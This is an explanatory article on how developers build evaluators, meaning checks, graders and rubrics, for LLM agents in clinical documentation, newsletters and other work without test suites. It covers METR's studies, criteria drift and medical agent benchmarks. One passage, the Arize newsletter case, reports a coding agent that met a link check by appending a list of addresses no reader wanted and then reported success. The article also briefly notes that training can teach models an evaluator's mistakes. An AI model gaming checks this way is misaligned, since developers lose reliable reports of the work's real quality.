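# Building evaluators for LLM agents where no compiler or test suite exists: content generation, healthcare and other expert work

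## Why software agents get feedback that other agents lack

An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task in several steps, usually with tools, records or other software. Coding agents are the best-known kind. A developer describes a bug, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the code and tries again. Companies also build agents for clinical documentation, legal drafting, marketing and other expert work. All of these agents need an evaluator, which is the system for judging whether an agent's work is good and whether a new version is better than the last. An evaluator can include program checks (tests that ordinary code can decide, such as whether a link resolves), graders, a set of test cases and human review. Software projects already come with compilers and tests, which provide a good part of the evaluator for a coding agent, but people who build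 other agents mostly have to make their own.

One such agent drafts clinical notes. It receives the transcript of a consultation, looks up the patient's record and writes a note for the doctor to read and sign. Another writes a weekly newsletter for a trade association. It searches the news, chooses half a dozen items and summarises them with links. For each run, the developers keep a trace, the full record of inputs, steps, tool calls and output, because a mistake's origin is often not visible in the finished text. If a note gives the wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug, the trace shows whether the agent never opened the medication list or opened it and copied the wrong line.

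### Three loops

An evaluator's verdict can feed back into an agent's work through three loops, and each places different demands on the evaluator.

In the run-time loop, the agent gets feedback on its output and revises it before anyone receives it. The newsletter agent finishes a draft, a program check finds that one link leads to an error page, and the agent looks for another source. Because the news changes each week, there is no stored answer to compare the draft with. The check has to finish before the newsletter is due.

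In the development loop, people change the agent. The clinic's developers might run the agent on sixty past consultations, score the notes, rewrite the agent's instructions and run the same sixty again. They keep the new instructions if the notes score better. Because the cases stay fixed, doctors can prepare reference answers in advance, and the scoring can take an afternoon. The scoring must be consistent, because if scores drift between runs for no reason, the developers will keep changes that did nothing.

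In the training loop, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the score as a reward to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This process can use many thousands of scored attempts, far more than a doctor could read, and the model can also learn the evaluator's mistakes.

### What a compiler and a test suite supply

A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and stops with an error where the code breaks the rules of the language. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For example, contributors to the open-source library stdlib-js wanted a function that extracts part of a string without splitting an emoji. One test calls the function to extract the part of "hello" between positions 0 and 3, and passes only if the result is "hel". Another uses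 a family emoji, which looks like one character but is stored as several. The programmer who wrote the function supplied 26 tests like these.

A coding agent can get feedback from a compiler or test suite in seconds and at almost no cost, so it can check its work after every edit. Apart from the occasional erratic test, the same code gets the same result each time. The feedback comes from outside the model, so wrong code still fails even when the model is confident in it. It also points to the fault, since a failed test prints its name, the expected value and the actual value, and a compiler error usually includes a line number.

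The blog essay *Coding Agents Are Outliers* gives a similar list and adds two advantages that have little to do with feedback. The people who build the models are programmers who use them every day, and the internet has many written accounts of how programmers work. These advantages probably help explain why coding agents came first, but they wouldn't help a clinic check whether its notes are good.

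The two example agents fare much worse on the same properties:

| Property | Code | Clinical note | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Seconds | Months, for effects on care | Days for clicks, months for renewals |
| Cheap | Almost free | A doctor's time | An editor's time |
| Repeatable | Nearly always | Doctors differ | Editors differ |
| From outside the model | Yes | For facts in the record | For links, names and dates |
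| Points to the fault | Test name or line number | Only if a reviewer explains | Only if a reviewer explains |

Other agents lack this feedback partly because the outcomes of their work come late. A clinical note mainly serves whoever treats the patient next, which may be a different doctor four months later. If an omission causes harm then, it will be hard to trace the harm to one missing sentence because so much else has happened in between. *Coding Agents Are Outliers* makes the same point about marketing, where success shows in customer engagement months later, and about legal advice, whose quality may become clear only when a case ends. Developers therefore score the work itself before the outcome is known and hope that the score predicts it.

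A second difficulty is that many outputs are acceptable. The test for "hel" works because there is one right answer, but two good doctors would write different notes of the same consultation, and an editor could fill the same issue with either of two sets of stories. A program that compared each draft with a stored example would fail good work for being different. Developers instead have to state what all good notes have in common in a rubric, a set of separate criteria for scoring an output.

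The standard is hard to state because much of it is experts' tacit knowledge. An editor may reject a story as wrong for the readership but be unable to explain why in terms a program could apply. *Coding Agents Are Outliers* argues that this tacit knowledge is the real reason coding is exceptional, and that a developer must either be an expert in the field or spend a long time among experts. Many developers then use a model grader, a language model that judges another model's output, to apply the expert's standard. This restores the speed and much of the low cost, but loses some of the independence because the verdict now comes from a language model too.

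### Code that passes its tests and still is not good enough

Maintainers of large software projects sometimes reject code that works, so the contrast so far makes software's feedback look more clear-cut than it is. *Coding Agents Are Outliers* states that contrast most strongly when it claims that code "either works or it doesn't".

In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measured how often this happens. It gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent did not see the tests that the original programmer had written. METR ran those tests on the agent's code. For one run per task, its reviewers also read the code and judged whether a maintainer could merge it into the project without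 substantial further work.

The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. None of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. A person would have needed about 26 minutes to fix even those that passed every test, roughly a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task. All of them lacked adequate tests of their own, three-quarters had gaps in their documentation, and three-quarters broke the project's rules on formatting or types.

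The result is striking but rests on few cases. Only four of the 15 reviewed submissions had passed the tests, so "all of them" refers to four submissions and "three-quarters" to three. The reviewers were METR staff, who estimated repair times by comparing the agent's code with the human original. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than a small company might keep.

METR addressed several of these objections in a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that takes real issues from open-source software and scores each fix with tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They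 accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR used that figure as the ceiling when it calculated the agents' scores. After that adjustment, the merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, and the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed.

Maintainers refused some changes over style, and others because the code broke something elsewhere or did not solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. METR did not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no chance to answer a reviewer, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations have followed it, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. It seems much safer to say that tests and maintainers apply different standards.

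In measurement theory, reliability is how far repeated or different judgements of the same output agree. A test suite is reliable almost by construction, but the maintainers were less so, since they rejected human work that their own projects had once accepted. Validity is how far a score measures the quality its users care about. The tests in METR's studies gave consistent results but measured something narrow, and passing them often did not mean that the code was ready to merge.

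Test suites can also misjudge whether code is correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five experienced engineers examined each. They judged 249 of them broken, about a third of the benchmark, while a parallel review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision found 200. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed correct code. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete code could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, models with an 80% pass rate were also passing a fair number of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

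The maintainer's decision is also an imperfect standard for judging an agent's work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from agents by the reason for rejection. Problems in the code accounted for 133, or 22%, and 99 of those were failed builds or tests. Other reasons included duplicating existing work, proposing a feature that nobody wanted and, in two cases, sending the change to the wrong branch of the project. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 pull requests and similarly concluded that the outcome alone does not separate an agent's ability from a project's way of working.

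Acceptance of a change can mislead too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' claimed fixes for performance problems. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a merged fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show whether the fix worked. Only one fix in nine included a test of speed, although speed is about as easy to measure as any property of software.

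Software differs from other fields in degree. Much of what makes code good can be checked automatically, and programmers have spent decades writing the checks, but a maintainer still has to judge the rest. Code can also confirm that the newsletter's links work and its dates are right, but an editor has to judge nearly everything that makes the issue worth reading. The clinical note probably falls in between, because many of its facts can be checked against the patient's record.

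### Progress on checkable and hard-to-score tasks

If mechanical feedback matters as much as this suggests, models should be further ahead where answers can be checked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 capability report, provides the most recent broad evidence. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

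METR also set tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers judged the designs. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's own wording is milder, "borderline-useful". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR (2026) had found a similar pattern when it examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, but on a separate, open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

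Newsroom America links the lag to how models are trained. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the solution, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. That explanation fits the results, but a handful of judgement tasks is too few to establish it, and Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well. The tasks on which models lagged include designing an evaluation and judging the quality of an argument, two of the jobs the newsletter's developers would most like to hand to a model.

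## Deciding what counts as a failure, and what ordinary code can check

In their online guide *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommend starting with error analysis. In this method, adapted from qualitative research, a person reads traces and works out what goes wrong in practice. They advise against starting with checks written in advance, as the clinic's developers would do if they listed everything a good note should contain and wrote a check for each item. They argue that an agent can fail in so many ways that such checks mostly cover errors the developers imagined.

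### Error analysis

The developers first gather about 100 traces from different kinds of patients and consultations. One person who knows the field, here a doctor, reads them and writes a free-form note about anything that makes the result less useful. The doctor does not have to explain the cause yet. The notes should also include problems unrelated to the model, such as a missing feature.

In each trace, the doctor usually notes only the first error, because it can cause several later ones. For example, if the agent never opened the medication list, the clinical note may give a wrong dose and then wrong advice about side effects, but the only failure to fix is that the agent didn't open the list.

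Husain and Shankar want a person to read at least the first 30 traces without a model's help, because its suggestions could bias the reader. After that, an agent can search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the doctor accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reading stops when further traces show no new kinds of failure.

Next, the doctor groups similar notes and counts each group. A language model can propose the groups, but someone has to check them. A model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues, although the first is a stability problem and the second is a speed problem.

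Suppose the doctor finds a problem in 45 of the 100 traces. The count might look like this:

| First failure in the trace | Traces | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Note is much too long | 16 | State a length in the agent's instructions |
| Note omits something the patient said | 13 | Build a model grader |
| Follow-up date is missing | 9 | Check with code |
| Note lists a drug the patient has stopped taking | 5 | Compare with the current medication list in code |
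| Dose is wrong | 2 | Check with code, despite the low count |

At this point, the developers decide which failures deserve an automatic check. The long notes probably don't, because nobody had told the agent how long a note should be. A check for a missing date takes a few lines of code, so it is worth writing even for an uncommon failure. A model grader takes far more work, since Husain and Shankar suggest labelling 100 to 200 examples for each failure it has to detect. They reserve such graders for failures that remain after the easy fixes and that the developers expect to work on repeatedly. As an exception to reading first, they let developers write a check straight away when a requirement is exact from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor.

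Two wrong doses matter more than 16 long notes, so frequency alone cannot determine which failures to fix first. Recording only the first failure in each trace also hides any later ones, which is one reason to repeat the analysis after each round of fixes. A sample of 100 traces is too small to find rare failures reliably. An error that affects 1% of notes would be absent from a random sample of that size about 37% of the time. Developers can search for rare failures, for instance among unusually long traces, but this cannot show how common those failures are.

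All this advice comes from practice. Husain and Shankar call it "sharp opinions" and say that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on their own projects. Some research supports one part of the advice, the claim that people cannot write down all their criteria before they see any outputs.

### Criteria drift

People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem criteria drift. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build checks.

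EvalGen has GPT-4 read the developer's prompt and suggest criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, either as code or as instructions for a model grader. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that agree best with those marks. It measures agreement by coverage, the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and by the false failure rate, the share of good outputs that they reject.

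Nine practitioners who had built LLM products tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. Their task was to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people, for example, first required every entity to be a proper noun and later required only that most of them be.

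Some disagreements between participants became visible only in the outputs. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the agent to leave Nike out, while another wanted it included without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only the second person's grades. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' ratings of how well the checks agreed with their grades ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8.

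The study was small and recruited volunteers through a Twitter post, so it cannot show how common criteria drift is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depended on the outputs people had seen, and a new model will produce new kinds of output. That seems plausible, but 40-minute sessions could not test it. Even if criteria do eventually settle, developers should expect to revise their list, and should regrade earlier outputs when they revise it.

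The researchers also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, against 49% for SPADE's nine. Each set also wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On information extracted from 84 medical calls, EvalGen's three checks did as well as SPADE's five, but each set caught only a third of the bad outputs. Having people choose the criteria seems to have helped, but the checks were still poor with the models of 2024.

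It is also unclear whether drift improves people's judgement. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study in which people assessed chatbot answers over several rounds, found that evaluators became familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but they tended to base their trust on the number of sources rather than on whether the sources were genuine.

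Drift also makes it hard to compare versions of an agent. If an editor grades one version of the newsletter agent in March and the next in June, a higher score could mean a better newsletter or a more lenient editor. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated control ideas in two waves, and the researchers subtracted each person's change on those ideas from that person's later ratings of AI-generated ones. The newsletter's developers could make a similar correction by mixing a few old issues into each new batch.

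*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, accepts that criteria should come from the outputs but argues that finding criteria is not enough for scoring. Developers also have to compare outputs with different scores to see which criteria distinguish them, and the resulting rules must cover every input.

### What ordinary code can decide

Once the developers have a list of failures, they can give each one to the cheapest method able to detect it. The participants in the EvalGen study mostly preferred code for formatting, counts and required or forbidden phrases, and a model grader for anything fuzzier. In practice, a single requirement often has a part that code can decide and a part that it can't:

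| Requirement | Code can decide whether | Someone must judge whether |
|---|---|---|
| Links | The address loads and came from the agent's sources | The page supports the sentence |
| Length | The word count is within the limit | The space went to the right things |
| Required fields | Each field is present and correctly formatted | The contents are true and useful |
| Quoted figures | The number appears in the source | The sentence uses it correctly |
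| Doses | The dose follows a stated rule or range | The drug and the rule suit this patient |

Links need two tests. Loading the address catches dead pages, while comparing it with the addresses in the trace catches links the agent made up, even if they happen to load.

For quoted figures, code can extract the numbers from a draft and look for them in the source, but it needs rules for units and rounding, since "about a third" and "33.4%" may be the same figure. Some figures are not in the source because the agent has to calculate them. For these, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on doctors' work, combines a language model with ordinary code. The model finds the stroke-risk score in the agent's free text, and the code calculates the correct score from the patient's coded diagnoses and compares the two, so the arithmetic doesn't depend on the model.

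Dose checks work well when there is a written protocol. One potassium protocol prescribes 10 milliequivalents (mEq) for every 0.1 by which the patient's level falls below 3.5. For a level of 3.1, the code calculates (3.5 − 3.1) ÷ 0.1 × 10 = 40 mEq and compares this with the order. But unless someone has written an exception into the rule, the code will also approve 40 mEq for a patient with failing kidneys, for whom extra potassium can be dangerous.

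A program check can fail correct work, as some of the tests in SWE-Bench Pro do. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found this even with multiple-choice questions in *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, where grading code marked correct answers wrong because of their format. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The researchers rewrote the code to accept the letter, the text of the answer or both, and to ignore capitalization and punctuation. They also had to allow for negation, presumably because "not B" contains the letter B. A looser check can start to pass wrong answers, so Husain and Shankar advise testing every condition in a program check on outputs that should pass and outputs that should fail.

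### Checking a record system after the agent has acted

Some agents also change things in other systems, for example by ordering a blood test. Developers can then check the order itself instead of relying on the agent's account of it. Mistakes in a live patient record could harm someone, so researchers test agents on simulated records.

The best-known example is probably MedAgentBench, a Stanford benchmark with 300 tasks of 10 types. The agent works in a simulated record system that accepts the same kinds of request as real hospital software. In one type of task, it has to look up a patient's latest potassium level and, if the level is low, order a replacement dose and a blood test for the next morning. The evaluation code works out the right response from the record and compares it with the agent's answer and orders. If the level is 4.1, which is normal, the agent should order nothing, so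 the code also has to fail an agent that places an unnecessary order.

In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues found that their agent ordered the blood test even when potassium was normal. The agent had applied "if" only to the replacement dose, and the researchers concede that a person might read the instruction the same way.

Scores on MedAgentBench have risen quickly. In the original study, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, passed 69.67% of tasks. Chen and colleagues reached 91% with GPT-4.1 by rewriting the agent's instructions and giving it better tools, including a calculator. In January 2026, *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI* (Buntz, 2026) reported 92.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had run with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. The agents used different tools and settings, so these scores are less useful for comparing the models themselves.

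Chen and colleagues then raised their score to 98% by adding a memory. After a failed task, a model read the evaluation code's result and added a short correction to the agent's instructions. One task was to order a new HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar, if the patient's last one was over a year old. It didn't cover patients who had never had the test, and the correction was to order it for them too. The task could reasonably be read either way, so some of the gain came from learning the benchmark's conventions.

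The researchers held out tasks that had not contributed to the memory, but the 300 tasks came from only 10 templates, so the held-out tasks closely resembled the others. On 300 new tasks chosen with a physician's help, the agent passed 266, or 88.67%, which is probably a better guide to its performance on unfamiliar requests. Formatting again caused trouble. When a patient had no heart-rate data, the agent reasoned soundly but failed because it answered "-1" once where the code required it twice.

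According to Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, MedAgentBench mostly sets single-step tasks, and it assesses the action an agent intends without verifying that the record changed correctly. PhysicianBench's 100 tasks come from real consultations between doctors and take 27 tool calls on average. Each task starts with a fresh copy of a patient's record. When the agent finishes, code queries the record system for, say, a prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency. Model graders assess what code cannot, such as clinical reasoning.

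GPT-5.5, the best model in May 2026 (newer ones have since appeared), completed 46.3% of these tasks, and it completed 28% of them on all three attempts. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and the average task has 6.7 checkpoints. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of tasks.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues also looked at why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed the checkpoints for actions. Most often, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never placed the order. Someone grading only the note would probably have passed the agent, so this is a strong reason to inspect the record too.

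Researchers can also make a task checkable by planting the answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAgentBench*, inserted errors such as physiologically impossible values into real patient data and asked agents to find them, so code could compare the agents' answers with an exact list. They also combined several questions into one task to make guessing less likely to succeed. Random guesses on five yes-or-no questions would all be right about 3% of the time. Their 75 tasks, many involving medical images, are still hard for recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57.3%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 50.7%.

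### A newsletter generator, run by run

Arize, a company that sells evaluation software, has described how it improved its own newsletter generator. The generator gives the company's recent tweets to Claude Sonnet, which groups them by theme and writes a draft with links. A coding agent repeatedly read the scores, changed the program and reran it on the same 100 tweets, in five batches of 20.

A model grader judged whether each newsletter was faithful to the tweets and well written. Code checked the other three requirements: the newsletter had to have the right headings and sections, every link in it had to come from the source data, and every tweet's address and outside link had to appear in the text. The table shows how many of the five batches passed after each change. A dash means Arize gives no figure.

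| Change | Faithfulness | Structure | No invented links | Link completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first run) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Full web addresses in the input | 3 | – | 4 | – |
| Instruction to copy addresses exactly; longer output allowed | 5 | – | 5 | 0 |
| List of all tweets added at the end | – | – | – | 3 |
| Link check corrected | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| List removed | – | – | – | 0 |
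| Link completeness replaced by a coverage grader | 5 | 5 | 5 | Coverage: 5 |

The model had been accurately copying the shortened addresses in tweets, so the agent's first fix was to replace them with the full ones before the model received the text. Invented links became much rarer, but faithfulness fell from five to three because the model had got digits wrong in the addresses of some tweets.

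Arize attributes this fall to chance, since the same code scored anywhere from three to five on different runs. That is easy to believe with only five batches, because a generator that passes 80% of batches in the long run would score five out of five about a third of the time, and three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The agent then told the model to copy addresses exactly and doubled the maximum length of its output. Both scores rose to five, but it is hard to say which change helped because the agent made them together. Link completeness stayed at zero because it conflicted with the prompt's instruction to merge related tweets. A paragraph that merges three tweets has no natural place for three separate links.

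The agent got around this by listing every tweet's address at the end of the newsletter. Three batches then passed. The other two failed because the check wrongly treated text such as "Booking.com" and "agent.py" as missing links. After the agent corrected this error, every batch passed every check. The structure check had also needed correcting, because it required an "Upcoming Events" section even when the instructions in the prompt were to omit it.

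The agent reported success, but when people at Arize read the newsletter, they found that it ended with a list of 20 web addresses that no reader would want. They had the list removed, and link completeness went back to zero. They decided that they had really wanted the newsletter to cover each tweet's content, with or without a link. The agent therefore replaced the link check with a model grader that decides whether each tweet is covered and passes a batch if at least 80% are. The five batches scored between 84% and 100%.

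This is criteria drift in a working project. The developers found out what they meant by completeness only when they saw a newsletter that met the literal requirement. Reading a few drafts before writing the checks might have revealed the conflict between merging and linking sooner. The new criterion is closer to what they wanted, but it moved the decision from code to a model. Arize doesn't mention comparing that model's verdicts with human ones. The lowest-scoring batch lost marks for omitting three retweets without comment, although the grader's rules allow such omissions. By Arize's count, three of the six rounds changed the evaluators and not the generator.

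## Rubrics: turning quality into separate criteria

Arize's coverage grader applied a simple rubric, with one yes-or-no question per tweet and a pass mark for the whole batch. Teachers marked essays with rubrics long before anyone applied them to language models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, takes its three main forms of rubric from education.

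A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgement, such as a mark from 1 to 5 for a clinical note. An analytic rubric grades several dimensions separately, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no items, such as "The note records the patient's penicillin allergy". Developers can see what to fix from a failed atomic item, but not from a holistic mark of 3 out of 5. But an atomic rubric covers only what its author thought to write down, while a doctor giving an overall mark can react to anything in the note.

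### Combining the answers into a score

Most rubrics with several criteria give each one a weight and take a weighted average:

Score = 100 × (sum of weight × satisfaction) ÷ (sum of weights)

Satisfaction is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Some rubrics allow values in between. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a model to grade the output on each criterion from 0 to 4, then rescales the grade to between 0 and 1.

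Suppose the clinic has three criteria, and the agent writes two poor notes:

| Note | Allergy recorded (5) | Treatment plan given (3) | No repetition (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 50 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 50 |

The two notes get the same average score, even though Note B, which reads well, could lead another doctor to prescribe a drug that harms the patient. Note A is nearly useless, but it contains the most important fact.

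Making the allergy a mandatory criterion works better than giving it a heavier weight. Any note that omits the allergy fails, and the score serves only to rank the notes that pass. If the allergy instead counts for 20, note B falls to 20, but note A rises to 80 despite having no treatment plan.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web and write long reports, gives mandatory criteria a weight of 4 or 5 and optional ones at most 3. But according to *Dr.Credit* (2026), which uses the benchmark, all the weights go into one sum. A report can therefore make up for failing a mandatory criterion by meeting enough optional ones.

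In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and programming tasks. They calculated the highest score a response could get if it failed one core criterion and met all the others. The average was 95% of the full score. Much of this follows from the number of criteria, since any rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria gives the same figure. Still, a high score on a long rubric is weak evidence that the response meets every core criterion.

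Rubrics can also include negative criteria, which subtract points. The clinic might add "The note states a symptom the patient never mentioned" with a weight of −4. The weights would then sum to 6, and a perfect note would score 10 ÷ 6 × 100 = 167 under the formula above. ResearchRubrics avoids this by dividing by the positive weights only. A perfect note then scores 100, and one that meets all three positive criteria but invents a symptom scores 60. A bad enough note can still score below zero, so some benchmarks treat negative scores as zero.

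A weighted sum also treats each criterion as independent of the others. Suppose the clinic adds "The plan contains no drug to which the patient is allergic". A note with no plan meets this criterion and earns points for safety. Chen, Han and colleagues describe research on such dependencies, where one criterion makes sense only if the output meets another or if some condition holds. Dependencies can also cause one omission to be penalized several times. A note with no diagnosis might fail one criterion for leaving it out, another for not supporting it with test results and a third for not explaining it to the patient. The simplest remedy is to state when a criterion applies and leave it out of both sums when it doesn't.

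The wording of a criterion can also change scores. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) found this with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Some criteria ask for "at least one of" several things, and others for "all of" them. If a 6-point criterion asks for at least one of three warning signs, an answer that names one sign earns 6 points. Splitting it into three 2-point criteria, one per sign, lowers that answer's score to 2. If the 6-point criterion instead asks for all three signs, an answer that names two earns nothing, but the same split raises its score to 4.

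Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria and regraded the same answers. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, depending on the models used, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by about 19 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same. Wording therefore probably matters little when developers compare two versions of an agent, but it could matter a lot if they plan to release the agent once it reaches a fixed score, such as 80.

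They recommend splitting, although they accept that the criterion's author may have intended the original wording. That would clearly be the case if a good answer could tell the patient either to call an ambulance or to go straight to hospital, since splitting the criterion would penalise an answer for giving only one of the two.

### Graded scales and yes-or-no questions

People often disagree when they score work on a graded scale. One doctor may give an answer a 3 for completeness while another gives it a 4. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a scoping review in health care, found studies in which evaluators interpreted the same criterion differently or struggled to choose between neighbouring grades.

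*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes Google's attempt to reduce this disagreement. The researchers broke graded questions about answers to health queries into yes-or-no questions, which they called Precise Boolean rubrics. Agreement was significantly higher with the yes-or-no questions, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders.

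The new lists were too long for people to use, so in the adaptive version Gemini chose the questions relevant to each query and answer. This cut grading time by more than half and made the method faster than the graded scales. Agreement stayed high, even though Gemini's choices matched the majority view of three medical experts only 77% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the rubrics could detect worse answers. A model answered health questions for 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, once with each person's full data and once without key measurements. An automated grader using yes-or-no questions consistently gave lower scores to the answers written without those measurements. With graded scales, the difference was smaller and inconsistent.

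That is good evidence for yes-or-no questions, but it concerns one defect, missing personal data, which a specific question can easily catch. Qualities that come in degrees, such as whether a newsletter's tone suits its readers, may be harder to split into yes-or-no questions, and Metwally and McDuff accept that graded scales are sometimes useful. Agreement also doesn't show that the questions are the right ones, since two doctors will nearly always agree on whether a note contains a date, whether or not the date matters.

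### Criteria for one case or for many

Some rubrics apply to a single case. For OpenAI's HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, nearly ten per conversation. A physician writing for one conversation can name the drug interaction that a good answer should mention. But the work is expensive, and most of the criteria can't be reused for other conversations.

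ResearchRubrics shows how long rubrics can take to produce. Its 2,593 criteria cover 101 requests and took more than 2,800 hours, about 28 per request. One person wrote each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made final changes. They had strong technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but were not necessarily specialists.

Much of this effort went into requirements that no user had stated. For example, someone who asks for an explanation of a medical treatment would expect it to cover side effects. Chen, Han and colleagues report that such implicit expectations make up 39.4% of the criteria, so a rubric based only on the wording of the request would have left out a large part of what these experts wanted. Even the best research agents of late 2025 averaged less than 68% on the full rubrics, and Sharma and colleagues name missed implicit context as one of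 the main reasons. Newer agents probably do better.

Criteria written for a single case suit the development loop, in which the clinic reruns the same sixty consultations. For the run-time loop, developers need criteria they can reuse across cases, because nobody has written a rubric for each new patient.

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) derived such criteria from HealthBench. The researchers took HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data and grouped those with similar meanings, using a language model's numerical representations of the text. For example, a criterion forbidding invented patient details and one forbidding invented laboratory results would both go into a group about unsupported information. After checking the groups by hand, the researchers wrote 29 general criteria. For each new request, a model rates each criterion's relevance on a five-point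 scale, and the grader uses only those with high ratings.

In this scoring scheme, meeting a positive criterion adds one point and meeting a negative one subtracts one. The criteria aren't weighted by importance, so a missed allergy could count no more than a formatting fault.

Yang and colleagues report that the criteria evaluate answers about as well as human-written rubrics. However, their main experiments used the criteria to train and prompt models, then graded the models' answers with the physicians' original rubrics. This can show that the criteria guide a model well, but it is only indirect evidence that they grade answers as well as the physicians' own. The savings also depended on starting with thousands of specific criteria. A clinic without them would first have to write some, perhaps for twenty or thirty consultations, and see which ones recur.

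### Criteria written by a model

It would be much cheaper to have a language model write the rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested this on 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. They selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. Models then chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves or with the human one:

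| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
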